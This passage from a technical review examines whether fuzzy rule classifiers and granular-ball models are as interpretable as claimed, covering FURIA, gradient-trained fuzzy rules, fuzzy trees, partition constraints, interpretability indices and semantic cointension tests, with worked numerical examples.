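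In their clustering paper, Xian and colleagues criticise the usual claim because a centre and a radius describe a finished ball but don't explain why the program kept or split that region. Their own method is interpretable in the sense that each of these choices has a stated reason. In the example above, the program could report that splitting the ball shortened the description by about 21 units. Their classification paper uses "interpretable" both in this sense and to describe the geometry of the balls.

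An engineer could use that record to debug the program, but a patient who wants to know why the classifier labelled her "high risk" would learn little from it. The classifier combines the scores of all the balls in each class and compares the totals, so a full explanation of one prediction involves every ball in the model, not just the one that contains the patient.

The experiments by Xian's, Yang's and Quadir's groups measured accuracy, agreement with known classes, robustness to wrong labels and running time, but none tested whether people could understand the balls.

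A model with many balls can be hard to read, and the clustering method produced an average of 866 per data set. But a model with only three balls can also be hard to read if it has many features. Xia and colleagues count a ball as two parameters, a centre and a radius, whatever the number of dimensions, but with 30 features the centre alone consists of 30 numbers. In the description-length classifier, each ball also has a variance for every feature, which makes 61 numbers with the radius. For the speech data in its benchmark, which have 617 features, each ball has 1,235 numbers.

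To check whether a case lies inside a 30-dimensional ball, a reader has to take 30 differences, square them and add them up. The result doesn't show which features matter. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, a difference of 0.5 on one feature produces about the same distance as a difference of 0.09 on all thirty. The radius also combines quantities such as age and blood pressure into one number with no medical meaning. Kovalerchuk and colleagues raised the same objection to adding a length to a weight.

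Thirty intervals, one per feature, would be easier to read than the ball but would describe a different granule. In two dimensions, a disc fills 79% of the smallest square that contains it. In 30 dimensions, a ball fills about two parts in 100 trillion of the corresponding box. Real cases don't spread evenly through the box, so the intervals would wrongly include fewer of them than this figure suggests, but a case could satisfy all thirty and still be well outside the ball. The rule "If fever and cough, then flu" avoids the problem because each condition concerns one named feature, and a reader can check it without arithmetic.

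## Learning a fuzzy rule classifier

A fuzzy rule classifier consists of rules such as "if glucose is high and age is high, then diabetes". Each condition uses one named feature, so a reader doesn't have to judge a distance in 30 dimensions. A program learns from labelled cases which features and words to put in each rule. The designer decides how the rules together produce an answer, and this decision is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in the rules.

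### From membership degrees to a decision

Each feature has a few linguistic terms, such as "low", "medium" and "high", with a membership function for each. A rule joins some of these terms with "and" and ends in a class. It may also have a weight, a number that scales its influence. To classify a case, the program goes through these steps:

1. For each condition in a rule, find the degree to which the case belongs to the term.
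2. Combine these degrees into one number, the rule's firing strength.
3. Multiply the firing strength by the rule's weight, if it has one.
4. Choose the class of the rule with the highest result. Some classifiers instead add up the results for each class and choose the class with the highest total.

In step 2, most programs either take the smallest degree or multiply the degrees together. With intervals, every degree is 0 or 1, so both methods give 1 if all the conditions hold and 0 otherwise. With fuzzy sets, the two methods can give different results. Suppose a patient matches two unweighted rules as follows.

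| Rule | Degrees | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If glucose is high and age is high, then diabetes | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 2. If body mass index is low and insulin is low, then no diabetes | 0.5 and 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

With the minimum, rule 1 scores higher, 0.6 to 0.5, and the output is "diabetes". With the product, rule 2 scores higher, 0.50 to 0.48, and the output is "no diabetes". The printed rules are the same in both cases, so a reader who knew all four degrees still couldn't predict the output without knowing whether the program uses the minimum or the product.

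*Compact Rule-Based Classifier Learning via Gradient Descent* (Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez, 2025) describes a family of formulas with a parameter λ, which gives the product when λ is 1 and approaches the minimum as λ grows. For this patient, the winner changes when λ is about 1.1. Step 4 can also change the winner. A third rule for diabetes with a firing strength of 0.05 makes no difference when the strongest rule decides, but if the program multiplies degrees and adds up the results for each class, diabetes now wins by 0.53 to 0.50.

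### FURIA and the beer data

The beer data set describes 400 beers by colour, bitterness and strength, and the task is to assign each to one of eight styles. The rule learner FURIA (Fuzzy Unordered Rule Induction Algorithm) classified 382 of them correctly (95.5%) in ten-fold cross-validation, which holds back a different tenth of the beers for testing each time. In *Factual and Counterfactual Explanation of Fuzzy Information Granules*, Stepin, Catala and colleagues (2021) found FURIA's accuracy on beer styles and vehicles comparable to a random forest's.

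FURIA, which Jens Hühn and Eyke Hüllermeier published in 2009, first learns rules with interval conditions and then softens the edges of each interval. It does this separately for every rule, so each rule has its own fuzzy sets. For example, one rule for classifying beers might fully accept colour values up to 4 and reject those above 6, while another fully accepts values up to 7 and rejects those above 12. Both sets describe lighter beers, but neither has a name. Stepin and colleagues describe such rules as having "local semantics" and no linguistic interpretability. A separate step therefore has to supply the words for any verbal explanation of a FURIA decision.

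The alternative is to define "low", "medium" and "high" once for each feature and make every rule use those definitions. Khaled, Kaymak and Genga (2025), in *Interpretable Fuzzy Systems For Forward Osmosis Desalination*, compared the two approaches for predicting how much water passes through a membrane. Three shared terms for each of three features give 27 possible rules, and they kept the 15 that fired often enough. The predictions were off by 7.0% on average, compared with 8.2% for an 18-rule model that gave each rule its own sets. The shared vocabulary didn't reduce accuracy here, but each figure is the best of 100 runs and the comparison covers only one data set.

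### Training a fixed number of rules by gradient descent

The Fuzzy Rule-based Reasoner, a learner developed by Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues, also uses shared terms. Before training, the user limits the number of rules and conditions per rule. In the main experiments, these limits were 15 rules and three conditions per rule.

Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, repeatedly makes small changes to numerical weights to reduce the error. It doesn't suit rules well because a condition concerns either age or glucose and can't shift gradually from one to the other. The Reasoner therefore gives each slot in a rule a weight for every feature, and each feature a weight for every term. The feature and term with the largest weights fill the slot. A slot can also stay empty, which multiplies the rule's firing strength by 1 and so leaves it unchanged.

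Multiplying several degrees often gives a number close to 0, which leaves the program little gradient to learn from. Early in training, the Reasoner therefore adds a small share of the sum of the degrees to their product, and it phases this out by the end. Without the added sum, average accuracy fell from 76.90% to 73.52%.

The terms are based on percentiles of the data. A value is "low" to degree 1 up to the 20th percentile, and the degree falls to 0 at the 40th. The degree for "high" rises from 0 at the 40th percentile to 1 at the 60th and above. "Medium" covers the middle and overlaps "low" so much that a value can be "low" to degree 0.5 and "medium" to degree 1, whereas in a strong fuzzy partition the degrees would add up to 1. Because the percentiles depend on the sample, a glucose level that is "high" among healthy adults might be "medium" in a diabetes clinic.

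On a well-known set of diabetes records, the Reasoner produced only six rules. Five are for patients without diabetes, including "if body mass index is low". The only rule for patients with diabetes is "if glucose level is high". A patient with high glucose and a low body mass index matches both rules, and the printed list omits the weights that help decide between them. Suppose her glucose is "high" to degree 0.7 and her body mass index is "low" to degree 0.6. If the weights are equal, the diabetes rule scores higher and she is classified as having diabetes. If the diabetes rule has a weight of 0.8 and the other rule has a weight of 1, the scores are 0.56 and 0.60, and she is classified as not having it.

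The experiments covered 40 data sets, each with 80 to 19,020 cases. The table shows averages for some of the methods. The genetic search breeds and selects sets of fuzzy rules, CART is a standard decision tree learner, and RRL uses gradient descent to learn rules without fuzzy sets.

| Method | Accuracy | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | 70.46% | 7.12 | 2.23 |
| Fuzzy Rule-based Reasoner | 76.90% | 13.77 | 1.94 |
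| CART | 80.67% | 39.75 | 5.75 |
| RRL | 82.33% | 99.85 | 8.43 |
| Random forest | 85.87% | not given | not given |

A version of the Reasoner that adds up the rules' results reached 78.00% accuracy. The main results list 32.32 rules for this version, but according to the appendix it used 50.04, and the model with 32.32 rules reached 77.36%. Both versions also appear to match or beat C4.5, another tree learner, which averaged 76.87%. But C4.5's individual results look unreliable. It scored 62.5% on the iris flower data, where CART scored 96.67%, and 100% on sonar signals, where CART scored 71.43%.

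The Reasoner fell much further behind CART when there were more than two classes. Going by the paper's results for individual data sets, it was on average 1.3 percentage points behind on the 25 data sets with two classes, but 9.8 points behind on the 14 with three or more. On a data set of zoo animals with seven classes, where a limit of 15 rules leaves only about two per class, the Reasoner was right 61% of the time and CART 95%. The beer data have eight styles, so the same limit would allow fewer than two rules per style on average.

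### Growing a fuzzy tree

In December 2025, the same researchers published a much faster learner. Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez (2025), in *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner*, adapt the way CART grows a tree. The program starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, choosing the one that leaves the least mixture of classes. It measures the mixture as

impurity = 1 − Σ p_c²,

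where p_c is the share of the total membership that belongs to class c. Take two lagers that are "pale" to degrees 0.9 and 0.8, and two stouts that are "pale" to degrees 0.1 and 0.2. Before the split, each style has half the total and the impurity is 0.5. Under "colour is pale", the lagers have 1.7 of the total membership of 2.0, a share of 0.85, and the impurity drops to 1 − 0.85² − 0.15² = 0.255. The program compares this drop of 0.245 with the drop from every other available term. It uses each feature at most once on a branch, and stops when the best drop is too small.

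CART also accounts for how many cases go down each branch. The fuzzy formula doesn't, so a term that slightly fits one beer and no others would count as perfectly pure. The program needs a minimum total membership to exclude such terms.

The method is fast because it never backtracks. With 10,000 cases, it took less than 100 seconds, while the genetic search took more than 10,000 seconds. On ten data sets, the method averaged 76.92% accuracy, with 10.40 rules and 2.28 conditions per rule, while CART averaged 81.77%. Adjusting the fuzzy sets to separate the classes better raised the method's average accuracy to 79.67%, but most of this gain came from an artificial data set called Ring, where accuracy rose from 59.86% to 83.70%. The average gain on the other nine was 0.4 percentage points.

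Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues conclude that their trees have roughly 4 to 13 times fewer rules than CART and C4.5. This isn't a like-for-like comparison, because the rule counts for CART, C4.5, the genetic search and the Reasoner match the earlier paper's averages over 40 data sets to two decimal places, while the trees' figure of 10.40 is for ten data sets. The comparison with the Reasoner also has a second problem. Six of its ten listed accuracies match those of the version that adds up results, but its rule count is from the version in which the strongest rule decides.

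### Alternating between accuracy and readability

Limiting the number of rules doesn't stop fuzzy sets from drifting together during training until "medium" and "high" cover almost the same values. Khaled, Kaymak and Genga (2026), in *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, address this in a system that predicts numbers, such as the output of a power plant, instead of classes. Each rule proposes a constant, and the prediction is an average of the constants weighted by firing strength. Every round of training has these steps:

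1. Keep the fuzzy sets as they are and calculate the constants that fit the data best.
2. Move and resize the sets to reduce the prediction error.
3. Move the centres of neighbouring sets so that their separation gets closer to a target of 0.5.

For sets with centres c₁ and c₂ and widths s₁ and s₂, on features scaled to run from 0 to 1, the separation is

D = √((c₁ − c₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²).

The tests covered nine data sets, with five rules for each. Ordinary training left average separations between 0.08 and 0.16, while the alternating method reached 0.50 on all nine. Average R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the mean, was only slightly lower with the alternating method, at 0.75 compared with 0.77. Two thirds of the drop came from a single data set on the noise of aircraft wings.

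The usual alternative is to minimise a single total, the prediction error plus a weighted penalty for poor separation. Khaled and colleagues tried 500 weights on each data set and got much worse results. On the power plant data, R² fell below 0.8 before the separation exceeded 0.25, whereas the alternating method had an R² of 0.92. They point out that a weighted sum can miss some of the best compromises, whatever the weight. But their weights ran from 0.01 to 10, and all of them may have been too high. On the power plant data, ordinary training leaves the fuzzy sets so close together that the penalty, by their formula, is at least 2.4. Even with the smallest weight, this adds 0.024 to the total, about eight times the prediction error of 0.003. The experiments therefore don't show how a weighted sum performs when accuracy has priority.

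The measure of separation is also questionable. It counts two sets with the same centre as well separated if one is much wider than the other, although nobody would call one "medium" and the other "high". With five sets, the formula requires unequal widths. Five centres spread evenly between 0 and 1 are 0.25 apart, so neighbouring widths must differ by 0.43 for D to reach 0.5.

### What readable rules cost in accuracy

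On average, the Reasoner was about 4 points less accurate than CART and 9 points less accurate than a random forest. The fuzzy sets do not seem to limit the fuzzy classifiers' accuracy, although Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues, who chose the sets for readability, suspect that they do. In their own check, a neural network that received only the degrees of "low", "medium" and "high" averaged 83.32%, and one that received the original measurements averaged 82.84%. The degrees evidently keep enough information to classify well, so the loss must come later, either from allowing only a few short rules or from failing to find the best ones. The results on Ring fit this explanation. The tree learner scored 59.86% there with the default fuzzy sets, but the Reasoner scored 84.41% with the same kind of sets.

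The loss in performance also varies between problems, and sometimes there is none. The Reasoner beat CART by 9 points on a set of heart disease records and by almost 16 on an artificial data set called Twonorm. Removing rules can even help. In *Hierarchical Decision Granules Optimization through the Principle of Justifiable Granularity*, Navarro-Almanza, Sanchez and colleagues extract rules from a decision tree, keep the parts with the best balance of coverage and specificity, and turn them into fuzzy rules. They report that a model compressed by 40% could outperform the original.

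Most of these comparisons use the number of rules to measure readability. None of the experiments had people read the rules and predict an output. Fewer rules usually mean less to read, but the count excludes the weights, the membership functions and the choice between minimum and product, all of which can decide the output. The count can also overstate how much there is to read. In the desalination experiment, the model with separate fuzzy sets had 18 rules, but only four are distinct to the one decimal place shown. Counted as four rules, it would be smaller than the model with 15 rules and a shared vocabulary. The definition of specificity by Navarro-Almanza and colleagues has a different drawback. It favours longer rules, because a rule scores higher the more features it mentions.

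### Translating fuzzy rules into crisp ones

A plain count also ignores how much the rules overlap. Fernandez-Peralta, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2025), in *Crisp complexity of fuzzy classifiers*, measure this by converting a fuzzy classifier into crisp rules, which either apply to a case or don't, and counting how many it takes to reproduce every decision. The method is for unweighted rules where the strongest one decides. Their example has two features and three rules:

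- If X₁ is low, then class 0.
- If X₂ is high, then class 1.
- If X₁ is high, then class 2.

For X₁, membership in "low" falls to zero at 4.96, where membership in "high" begins. For X₂, membership in "high" begins at 1.19. These two boundaries divide the cases into four regions. In the two regions where X₂ is at most 1.19, only one fuzzy rule applies, so each region needs one crisp rule. In the other two, either of two fuzzy rules can determine the class, so each region needs two crisp rules. One of these is "if X₁ is below 4.96, X₂ is above 1.19, and X₁ is at least as low as X₂ is high, then class 0". The three fuzzy rules therefore become six crisp ones.

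The conversion shows how the rules compete. When X₁ is 3, it is "low" to degree 0.51. If X₂ is 2, it is "high" to degree 0.30 and the answer is class 0. If X₂ is 3, it is "high" to degree 0.67 and the answer is class 1. The answer changes when X₂ is about 2.56, which a reader couldn't work out from the three fuzzy rules alone.

In general, the program looks for every combination of rules that can apply to the same case when no other rules do. A combination of i rules produces i crisp rules, so N fuzzy rules can produce at most N × 2^(N−1) crisp ones, which is 80 for five rules and 5,120 for ten. The numbers in the experiments varied widely but were usually well below this limit. These are some of the models, all found by a genetic search.

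| Data set | Fuzzy rules | Crisp rules | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 5 | 16 | 0.98 |
| Iris | 4 | 19 | 0.76 |
| Iris | 4 | 4 | 0.96 |
| Australian credit | 5 | 63 | 0.82 |
| Australian credit | 3 | 4 | 0.86 |
| Vehicle | 10 | 1,024 | 0.55 |

Five fuzzy rules became 16 crisp rules on one data set and 63 on another. On the same data, two models with four fuzzy rules each became 19 and 4 crisp rules, and the model with 4 crisp rules was far more accurate. Programs that learn crisp rules directly often produced even fewer rules. RIPPER, for example, produced 16 rules on the vehicle data, with an accuracy of 0.68.

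The converted rules aren't necessarily easier to read. Many still contain comparisons such as "X₁ is at least as low as X₂ is high", which a reader can't check without the membership functions. The regions can also have awkward shapes. Cutting them into boxes, so that each feature has a lower and upper bound, raises the count from 16 to 121 for the first iris model and from 63 to 1,399 for the first credit model. These totals would matter to an auditor who has to check the whole model, but a loan applicant who wants to understand one decision needs only the crisp rules for the region that contains her case.

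## Checking that granules mean what their labels say

Swapping the words "low" and "high" throughout a fuzzy model would not change its accuracy or its numbers of fuzzy rules, conditions and crisp rules. But a rule about high glucose would now mention low glucose. To catch such mistakes, designers have to examine how the words relate to the fuzzy sets. They can run several checks by computer before anyone reads the model.

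### Constraints on fuzzy sets

Alonso, Castiello and Mencar's *Interpretability of Fuzzy Systems* lists the constraints that designers use most often. Some apply to a single fuzzy set. A set is normal if at least one value belongs to it to degree 1, so that its label has a clear example. It is convex if any value between two others belongs to it at least as strongly as the weaker of the two. For example, if 22°C and 28°C are both "warm" to degree 0.6, 25°C must be "warm" to at least that degree.

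Other constraints apply to a partition, which is the collection of fuzzy sets for one feature:

- Coverage: every value belongs to at least one set to a minimum degree, usually 0.5.
- Distinguishability: sets with different names cover clearly different values, although neighbours may overlap.
- Order: "low" comes before "medium", and "medium" before "high".
- Number: people can remember all the terms, which means nine at most and usually three to five.
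- Special values: some sets peak at values that matter in the field, such as the freezing point of water.

A strong fuzzy partition also requires the membership degrees to add to 1 at every value. *Interpretability of Linguistic Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems* (Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera, 2011) lists a looser version called complementarity, in which the total only has to be close to 1.

Suppose a humidifier's controller uses three terms for humidity. "Low" peaks at 0% and falls to zero at 50%. "Medium" peaks at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. "High" rises from zero at 50% to its peak at 100%. The three terms form a strong fuzzy partition. At 30% humidity, for instance, the air is "low" to degree 0.4 and "medium" to degree 0.6.

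A program then tunes the controller on data and moves the peak of "low" to 45%, so that it fades to nothing at 95%. "Low" is now a copy of "medium", shifted by five percentage points. To measure the overlap, one can use the Jaccard index, which Khaled and colleagues define as

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

This is the area under both membership functions divided by the area under at least one of them. It is 0 for sets that don't overlap and 1 for identical sets.

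| Check | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Normal and convex | yes | yes |
| Peaks of "low", "medium" and "high" | 0%, 50%, 100% | 45%, 50%, 100% |
| Worst coverage of any value | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Jaccard index of "low" and "medium" | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Total of the degrees | always 1 | from 0.1 to 1.9 |

After training, completely dry air is "low" only to degree 0.1, while air at 60% humidity is "low" to degree 0.7. The rule "if humidity is low, switch on" therefore fires more strongly in damp air than in dry air. The sets are still normal, convex and in the right order, so only the last three checks reveal the problem.

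Coverage and distinguishability conflict, since moving two sets apart reduces their overlap but can leave a gap between them. The usual compromise is to make neighbouring sets cross at degree 0.5. Even then, the rules may cover some cases poorly. Alonso and colleagues want at least one rule to fire to a degree of about 0.5 for every possible input. With the original humidity partition, a similar one for temperature and a rule for every pair of terms, taking the minimum of the two membership degrees guarantees this. Multiplying them doesn't, because a case halfway between two terms on both features fires each matching rule only to degree 0.25.

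Besides penalising poor separation during training, designers can penalise poor coverage or merge similar fuzzy sets, as in earlier methods that Khaled and colleagues describe. The fuzzy tree learner from the previous section has some constraints built in. When Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues tune its fuzzy sets, they encode the meeting points of neighbouring sets together, so the terms stay in order and cover the whole range.

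But a partition can satisfy all these constraints and still mislead. If "low" humidity peaks at 0%, "medium" at 5% and "high" at 100%, and neighbours cross at 0.5, the sets form a strong partition in the right order, and "low" and "medium" hardly overlap. Yet air at 10% humidity, which most people would call very dry, is "medium" to degree 0.95. No check on the shapes of the sets can detect this error, because it depends on what people mean by the words.

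One remedy is to ask those people first. *COLIBRI Fuzzy Model* (2025) describes how researchers fitted fuzzy sets for colour words to survey answers, choosing the partition with the smallest average error. One experiment, on nine categories of hue, had 26 participants, and the researchers excluded two as outliers. The fitted sets are based on how people use the words, but a reader may still use them differently from the average of the remaining 24 participants.

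### Counting rules and scoring partitions

Structural indices measure how much there is to read. The simplest are the number of rules and the total number of conditions. In 2003, Detlef Nauck proposed an index for fuzzy classifiers that combines size with the quality of the partitions:

I = comp × cov × part.

Comp is the number of classes divided by the total number of conditions in all the rules. For a feature with p fuzzy sets, part is 1/(p − 1), so it falls as the number of fuzzy sets rises. Cov is the average of a score over the feature's range. The score at value x depends on h(x), the sum of the membership degrees there. It is h(x) if h(x) is at most 1, and (p − h(x))/(p − 1) otherwise, so a strong fuzzy partition has a cov of 1. The index uses the averages of cov and part over all the features.

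Take a classifier with two classes, five conditions in total, and two features with three terms each. If both partitions are strong, then

I = 2/5 × 1 × 1/2 = 0.20.

If the badly tuned humidity partition replaces one of the partitions, its cov of 0.72 lowers the average to 0.86 and the index to 0.172. If the designer instead keeps the good partitions and adds one condition to a rule, the index falls to 2/6 × 1 × 1/2 = 0.167. One extra condition therefore lowers the index slightly more than a "low" that fits damp air better than dry air. Swapping the names "low" and "high" leaves the index unchanged, because the formula doesn't use the names of the terms.

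Muda's *Interpretability studies in Granular Computing* (2022) extends Nauck's index to type-2 fuzzy sets, which give each value an upper and a lower membership degree to allow for uncertain data. The extension doesn't add a check on the words used as labels.

Gacto and colleagues sort the available measures by what they assess and where.

| | Rules | Partitions |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | number of rules and conditions | number of features and membership functions |
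| Meaning | consistency, number of rules that fire together, cointension | coverage, normality, distinguishability, complementarity |

Nauck's index draws on three of the four cells. It does not measure the meaning of the rules, so two rules with the same conditions and opposite conclusions would not lower the score. Gacto and colleagues found that most research used measures of complexity and that no measure of meaning was widely accepted. One reason to measure complexity is that short-term memory is limited. Alonso and colleagues distinguish readability, which is how easily a person can read a model, from comprehensibility, which is whether she grasps its content and behaviour. Having fewer rules might not improve either. *Interpretability and complexity of design in the creation of fuzzy logic systems* points out that many studies had claimed a benefit from reducing the number of rules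 without considering how people perceive it.

Gacto's group also developed an index that compares the fuzzy sets after tuning with the ones the designer started from. It is the geometric mean of three scores, which measure how far the sets have moved, how much their shapes have changed and how much of their area still matches. One very low score pulls down the whole index, so scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 give 0.42, where an ordinary average would give 0.60. If an expert approved the original sets, a high index is evidence that the tuned ones still mean roughly what she intended, but if the original sets came from percentiles of the data, it shows only that tuning preserved an arbitrary choice.

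### Semantic cointension

In the 1980s, the machine learning researcher Ryszard Michalski set a more ambitious standard, the comprehensibility postulate. He wanted programs that learn from data to produce symbolic descriptions "semantically and structurally similar to those a human expert might produce". Each part of a description should be a single chunk of information that a person can put directly into ordinary language. Counting rules helps assess structural similarity but not semantic similarity, which depends on what readers take the rules to mean.

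Corrado Mencar, Ciro Castiello and Anna Maria Fanelli address the semantic half with the idea of semantic cointension, which builds on a term of Zadeh's. A fuzzy model's membership functions and formulas fix its explicit meaning, while its wording has an implicit meaning for the reader. The two meanings are cointensive if they cover nearly the same cases. Gacto and colleagues instead define cointension as closeness between the model and the system it describes, which is nearer to accuracy. A model could reproduce a power plant's behaviour perfectly and still define "high" in a way that no operator would recognise.

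The implicit meaning is in the reader's head, and Mencar, Castiello and Fanelli (2011), in *Interpretability assessment of fuzzy knowledge bases*, acknowledge that it is hard to extract. They therefore rely on an assumption about it. Because fuzzy rules look like logical statements, they expect readers to apply the ordinary laws of logic to them. The test checks whether the model obeys these laws too:

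1. Treat each condition, such as "temperature is high", as a statement that is either true or false. The rules for a class then form a Boolean proposition, which is a combination of such statements with "and", "or" and "not".
2. Use the laws of logic to find a shorter proposition that is true in the same circumstances.
3. Turn the shorter proposition back into fuzzy rules with the original membership functions.
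4. Classify the same cases with both sets of rules and compare their performance.

If the two perform about equally well, the model passes. If not, a reader who simplified the rules in her head would get a different classifier. For step 2, Mencar, Castiello and Fanelli (2009) used truth tables and the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, an exact method for simplifying logic. *Design of fuzzy rule-based classifiers with semantic cointension* (Mencar, Castiello and Fanelli, 2011) instead uses Espresso, a faster program.

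For a small illustration, take these rules:

- If temperature is high and the cough is severe, then flu.
- If temperature is high and the cough is not severe, then flu.
- If temperature is not high, then no flu.

By ordinary logic, the first two rules reduce to "if temperature is high, then flu", and a reader would conclude that the cough makes no difference. But a patient's temperature might be "high" to degree 0.6 and her cough "severe" to degree 0.5. The simplified rules classify her as having flu, by 0.6 to 0.4. With the original three rules, her classification depends on the formulas.

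| How the program combines degrees and rules | Flu | No flu | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, strongest rule decides | 0.50 | 0.40 | flu |
| Product, strongest rule decides | 0.30 | 0.40 | no flu |
| Product, results added up for each class | 0.60 | 0.40 | flu |

In the first and third versions, the original and simplified rules give the same answer for every possible patient. In the second, the cough can change the answer, although the rules imply that it can't. If the degrees for temperature and cough were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two sets of rules would give different answers for 7.5% of patients. The test can therefore reveal a problem that isn't visible in the fuzzy sets or the printed rules.

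The problem arises here because two rules for flu apply to the same patient and the program uses only one. *An empirical study on interpretability indexes through multi-objective evolutionary algorithms* suggests that such interactions matter more generally. When the researchers searched for models in which few rules apply at once, they also minimised the Logical View Index, a score based on how well a model obeys logical laws.

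### Which classifiers passed

The 2009 paper gives one example of a classifier that passes and one that fails. In the first of their 2011 papers, Mencar and colleagues tested existing classifiers that several learning methods had produced from the same benchmark data. Some failed, even though they counted as interpretable by structural measures. A model with few rules and well-shaped fuzzy sets may therefore still not behave as its wording implies.

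*Assessment of semantic cointension of fuzzy rule-based classifiers in a medical context* (Castiello, Fanelli and Mencar, 2011) applied the test to classifiers that predict the course of IgA nephropathy, a kidney disease. All of them were highly interpretable by structural measures. The researchers concluded that the test can assess meaning as well as structure, and that it takes account of how the rules work together. In a related project, *Modeling interpretable fuzzy rule-based classifiers for Medical Decision Support* (Castiello and Mencar, 2012) presented a classifier that sorts the progression to kidney failure into "short", "medium" and "long", though a patient would still need to know how many years count as "medium". Castiello and Mencar judged its accuracy satisfactory compared with neural networks.

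Designers can also aim for cointension from the start. In their design paper, Mencar and colleagues extract rules with a program called DCf, then simplify them with Espresso. They report that the resulting models have good accuracy and are simple enough to read.

None of these tests involved readers. They use the laws of logic as a substitute for the reader's understanding, but those laws don't determine which temperatures are high. Someone could swap "high" and "low" in every rule, or start "high" at 36°C instead of 38°C, and the rules would simplify in exactly the same way. Mencar and colleagues describe obeying logical laws as only part of cointension, so failing the test is stronger evidence against cointension than passing is for it.

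A model can also pass trivially, because simplification changes nothing if its rules are already as short as logic allows. Comparing accuracy can hide disagreements too. Two classifiers can each classify 90 of 100 patients correctly and still disagree on 20, if they make their mistakes on different patients. In the flu example, every patient whose answer changes has a temperature that is "high" to a degree between 0.50 and 0.67. These are borderline cases, so the original rules might be right about half of them and the simplified rules about the other half. A designer should therefore count how often the two versions give different answers, as well as comparing their accuracy.

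### Do fuzzy models deserve their reputation?

Hüllermeier, one of FURIA's developers, doubts that granules mean what their labels say. In *Does machine learning need fuzzy logic?* (2015), he complains that many researchers equate "fuzzy" with "linguistic" and "linguistic" with "interpretable". He says they almost never present a learned model and inspect it carefully, as they would have to do to support the claim. He also considers interpretability indices disputable and less objective than they appear. In his view, fuzzy learning methods produce models that are no easier to interpret than others, and often harder.

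He questions the assumption that people understand rules more easily than formulas. Medical researchers like logistic regression, which adds up weighted risk factors, because each weight gives the direction and strength of one factor's influence. Rule models are almost absent from that field. This preference is evidence of what researchers accept, but it doesn't show that they could predict a formula's output. He also objects to the number of rules a model can need. With three terms per feature, a model with a rule for every combination needs 243 rules for five features and 59,049 for ten. Limiting the model's size can address this objection but makes the model somewhat less accurate.

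Labels that someone adds after training are harder to defend. Hüllermeier argues that fuzzy sets learned from a random sample are partly random, so they match what people mean by a word only by chance. More data wouldn't necessarily help, because the ages in a population don't form separate clumps of "young", "middle-aged" and "old". Suppose a program ends the core of "young" at the 20th percentile of a population whose ages are spread evenly from 0 to 80. The true cutoff is age 16, but estimates from samples of 100 people would typically be off by about three years in either direction. Even a perfect estimate would leave people in their twenties out of the core.

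Readers also need to know what a label refers to. In Hüllermeier's example from the iris flower data, "petal length is medium" means nothing to anyone but a botanist. He finds an interval such as 3.5 to 5.1 clearer, despite its artificial boundaries. Designers could print the range beside the word, which would answer this objection but not the one about random samples.

He accepts that fuzzy logic can help people build interpretable models, and that experts understand the rules they write themselves. But when a program learns the rules, people use a model they didn't write. Alonso and colleagues describe a similar shift. Until about 1990, experts wrote most fuzzy models, which were small and easy to read, and the models' reputation for being readable dates from that period. In the following decade, researchers turned to learning from data and obtained accurate models with extremely complicated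 rules.

Fuzzy researchers had conceded the central point before Hüllermeier's paper. José Alonso and Luis Magdalena, who edited the 2011 *Special issue on interpretable fuzzy systems*, called it a "misleading but widely extended" belief that fuzzy systems are interpretable however people design them. They maintained that fuzzy logic still helps, because its terms and rules are close to natural language. Alonso and colleagues also say that interpretability takes careful design, guided by constraints and indices. In their view, the most important reason to use interpretable fuzzy models is trust, because these models can convince users that they are reliable. But a user may also find a model convincing because she has misread its labels.

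The claim that Hüllermeier criticised still appears in the literature. *Interpretable Style Takagi-Sugeno-Kang Fuzzy Clustering* (2025) supports its method by citing the statement that fuzzy models "can easily be understood and interpreted by a human user or data analyst". Hüllermeier had used these words to describe what many researchers take for granted.

Researchers still disagree about whether an index can replace a reader's judgement, but the limited evidence from people suggests that it can't. *Looking for a good fuzzy system interpretability index* (Alonso and two colleagues, 2009) reports a web poll that evaluated the most common indices. The answers varied enormously, although the researchers could identify some groups of similar users. They concluded that no single numerical index would be widely accepted and that an index should adapt to the problem and the user. *Assessing the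 Interpretability of Fuzzy Rule Bases* (Pontoizeau, Caillière and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that calculates several criteria from the literature, and a user study that tested them. Some criteria captured features that made rules significantly more interpretable in practice, while others mattered less than the researchers had expected.

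## Putting a fuzzy model's decision into words, and how readers judged the result

The checks in the previous section apply to a whole model, but a user more often asks about one decision. She may ask why a program labelled her beer a pilsner, which calls for a factual explanation, or what would have made it a lager, which calls for a counterfactual one. In *An empirical study on how humans appreciate automated counterfactual explanations*, Stepin, Alonso-Moral and colleagues (2022) generate both kinds from fuzzy rules and ask people to rate the counterfactual ones. Their classifier is the FURIA model that sorts beers into eight styles.

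### From the winning rule to a sentence

To build a factual explanation, the program takes the predicted class's rule with the highest weighted firing strength. All the weights in the beer classifier are 1, so this is the rule that fires most strongly. The program then puts the rule into a sentence template, which takes little more than copying if the rules share a vocabulary. For example, "If colour is pale and strength is standard, then Blanche" becomes "the beer is a Blanche because its colour is pale and its strength is standard".

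The sentence doesn't show how close the decision was. If the winning rule fires to degree 0.51, the wording is the same whether the best rule for another style fires to degree 0.50 or 0.05. Counterfactual explanations add some information about the alternatives. For each of the other seven styles, the program picks one rule that leads to that style and rewrites it as a sentence such as "the beer would be a stout if its colour were black". A complete explanation of one beer has one factual part and seven counterfactual parts.

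### Finding a word for an unnamed fuzzy set

FURIA's rules need an extra step because their fuzzy sets have no names. Expert brewers supplied the vocabulary. On the colour scale, for example, "pale" runs from 0 to 3, "straw" to 7.5, "amber" to 19, "brown" to 29 and "black" to 45. The program matches each unnamed set to this vocabulary by linguistic approximation:

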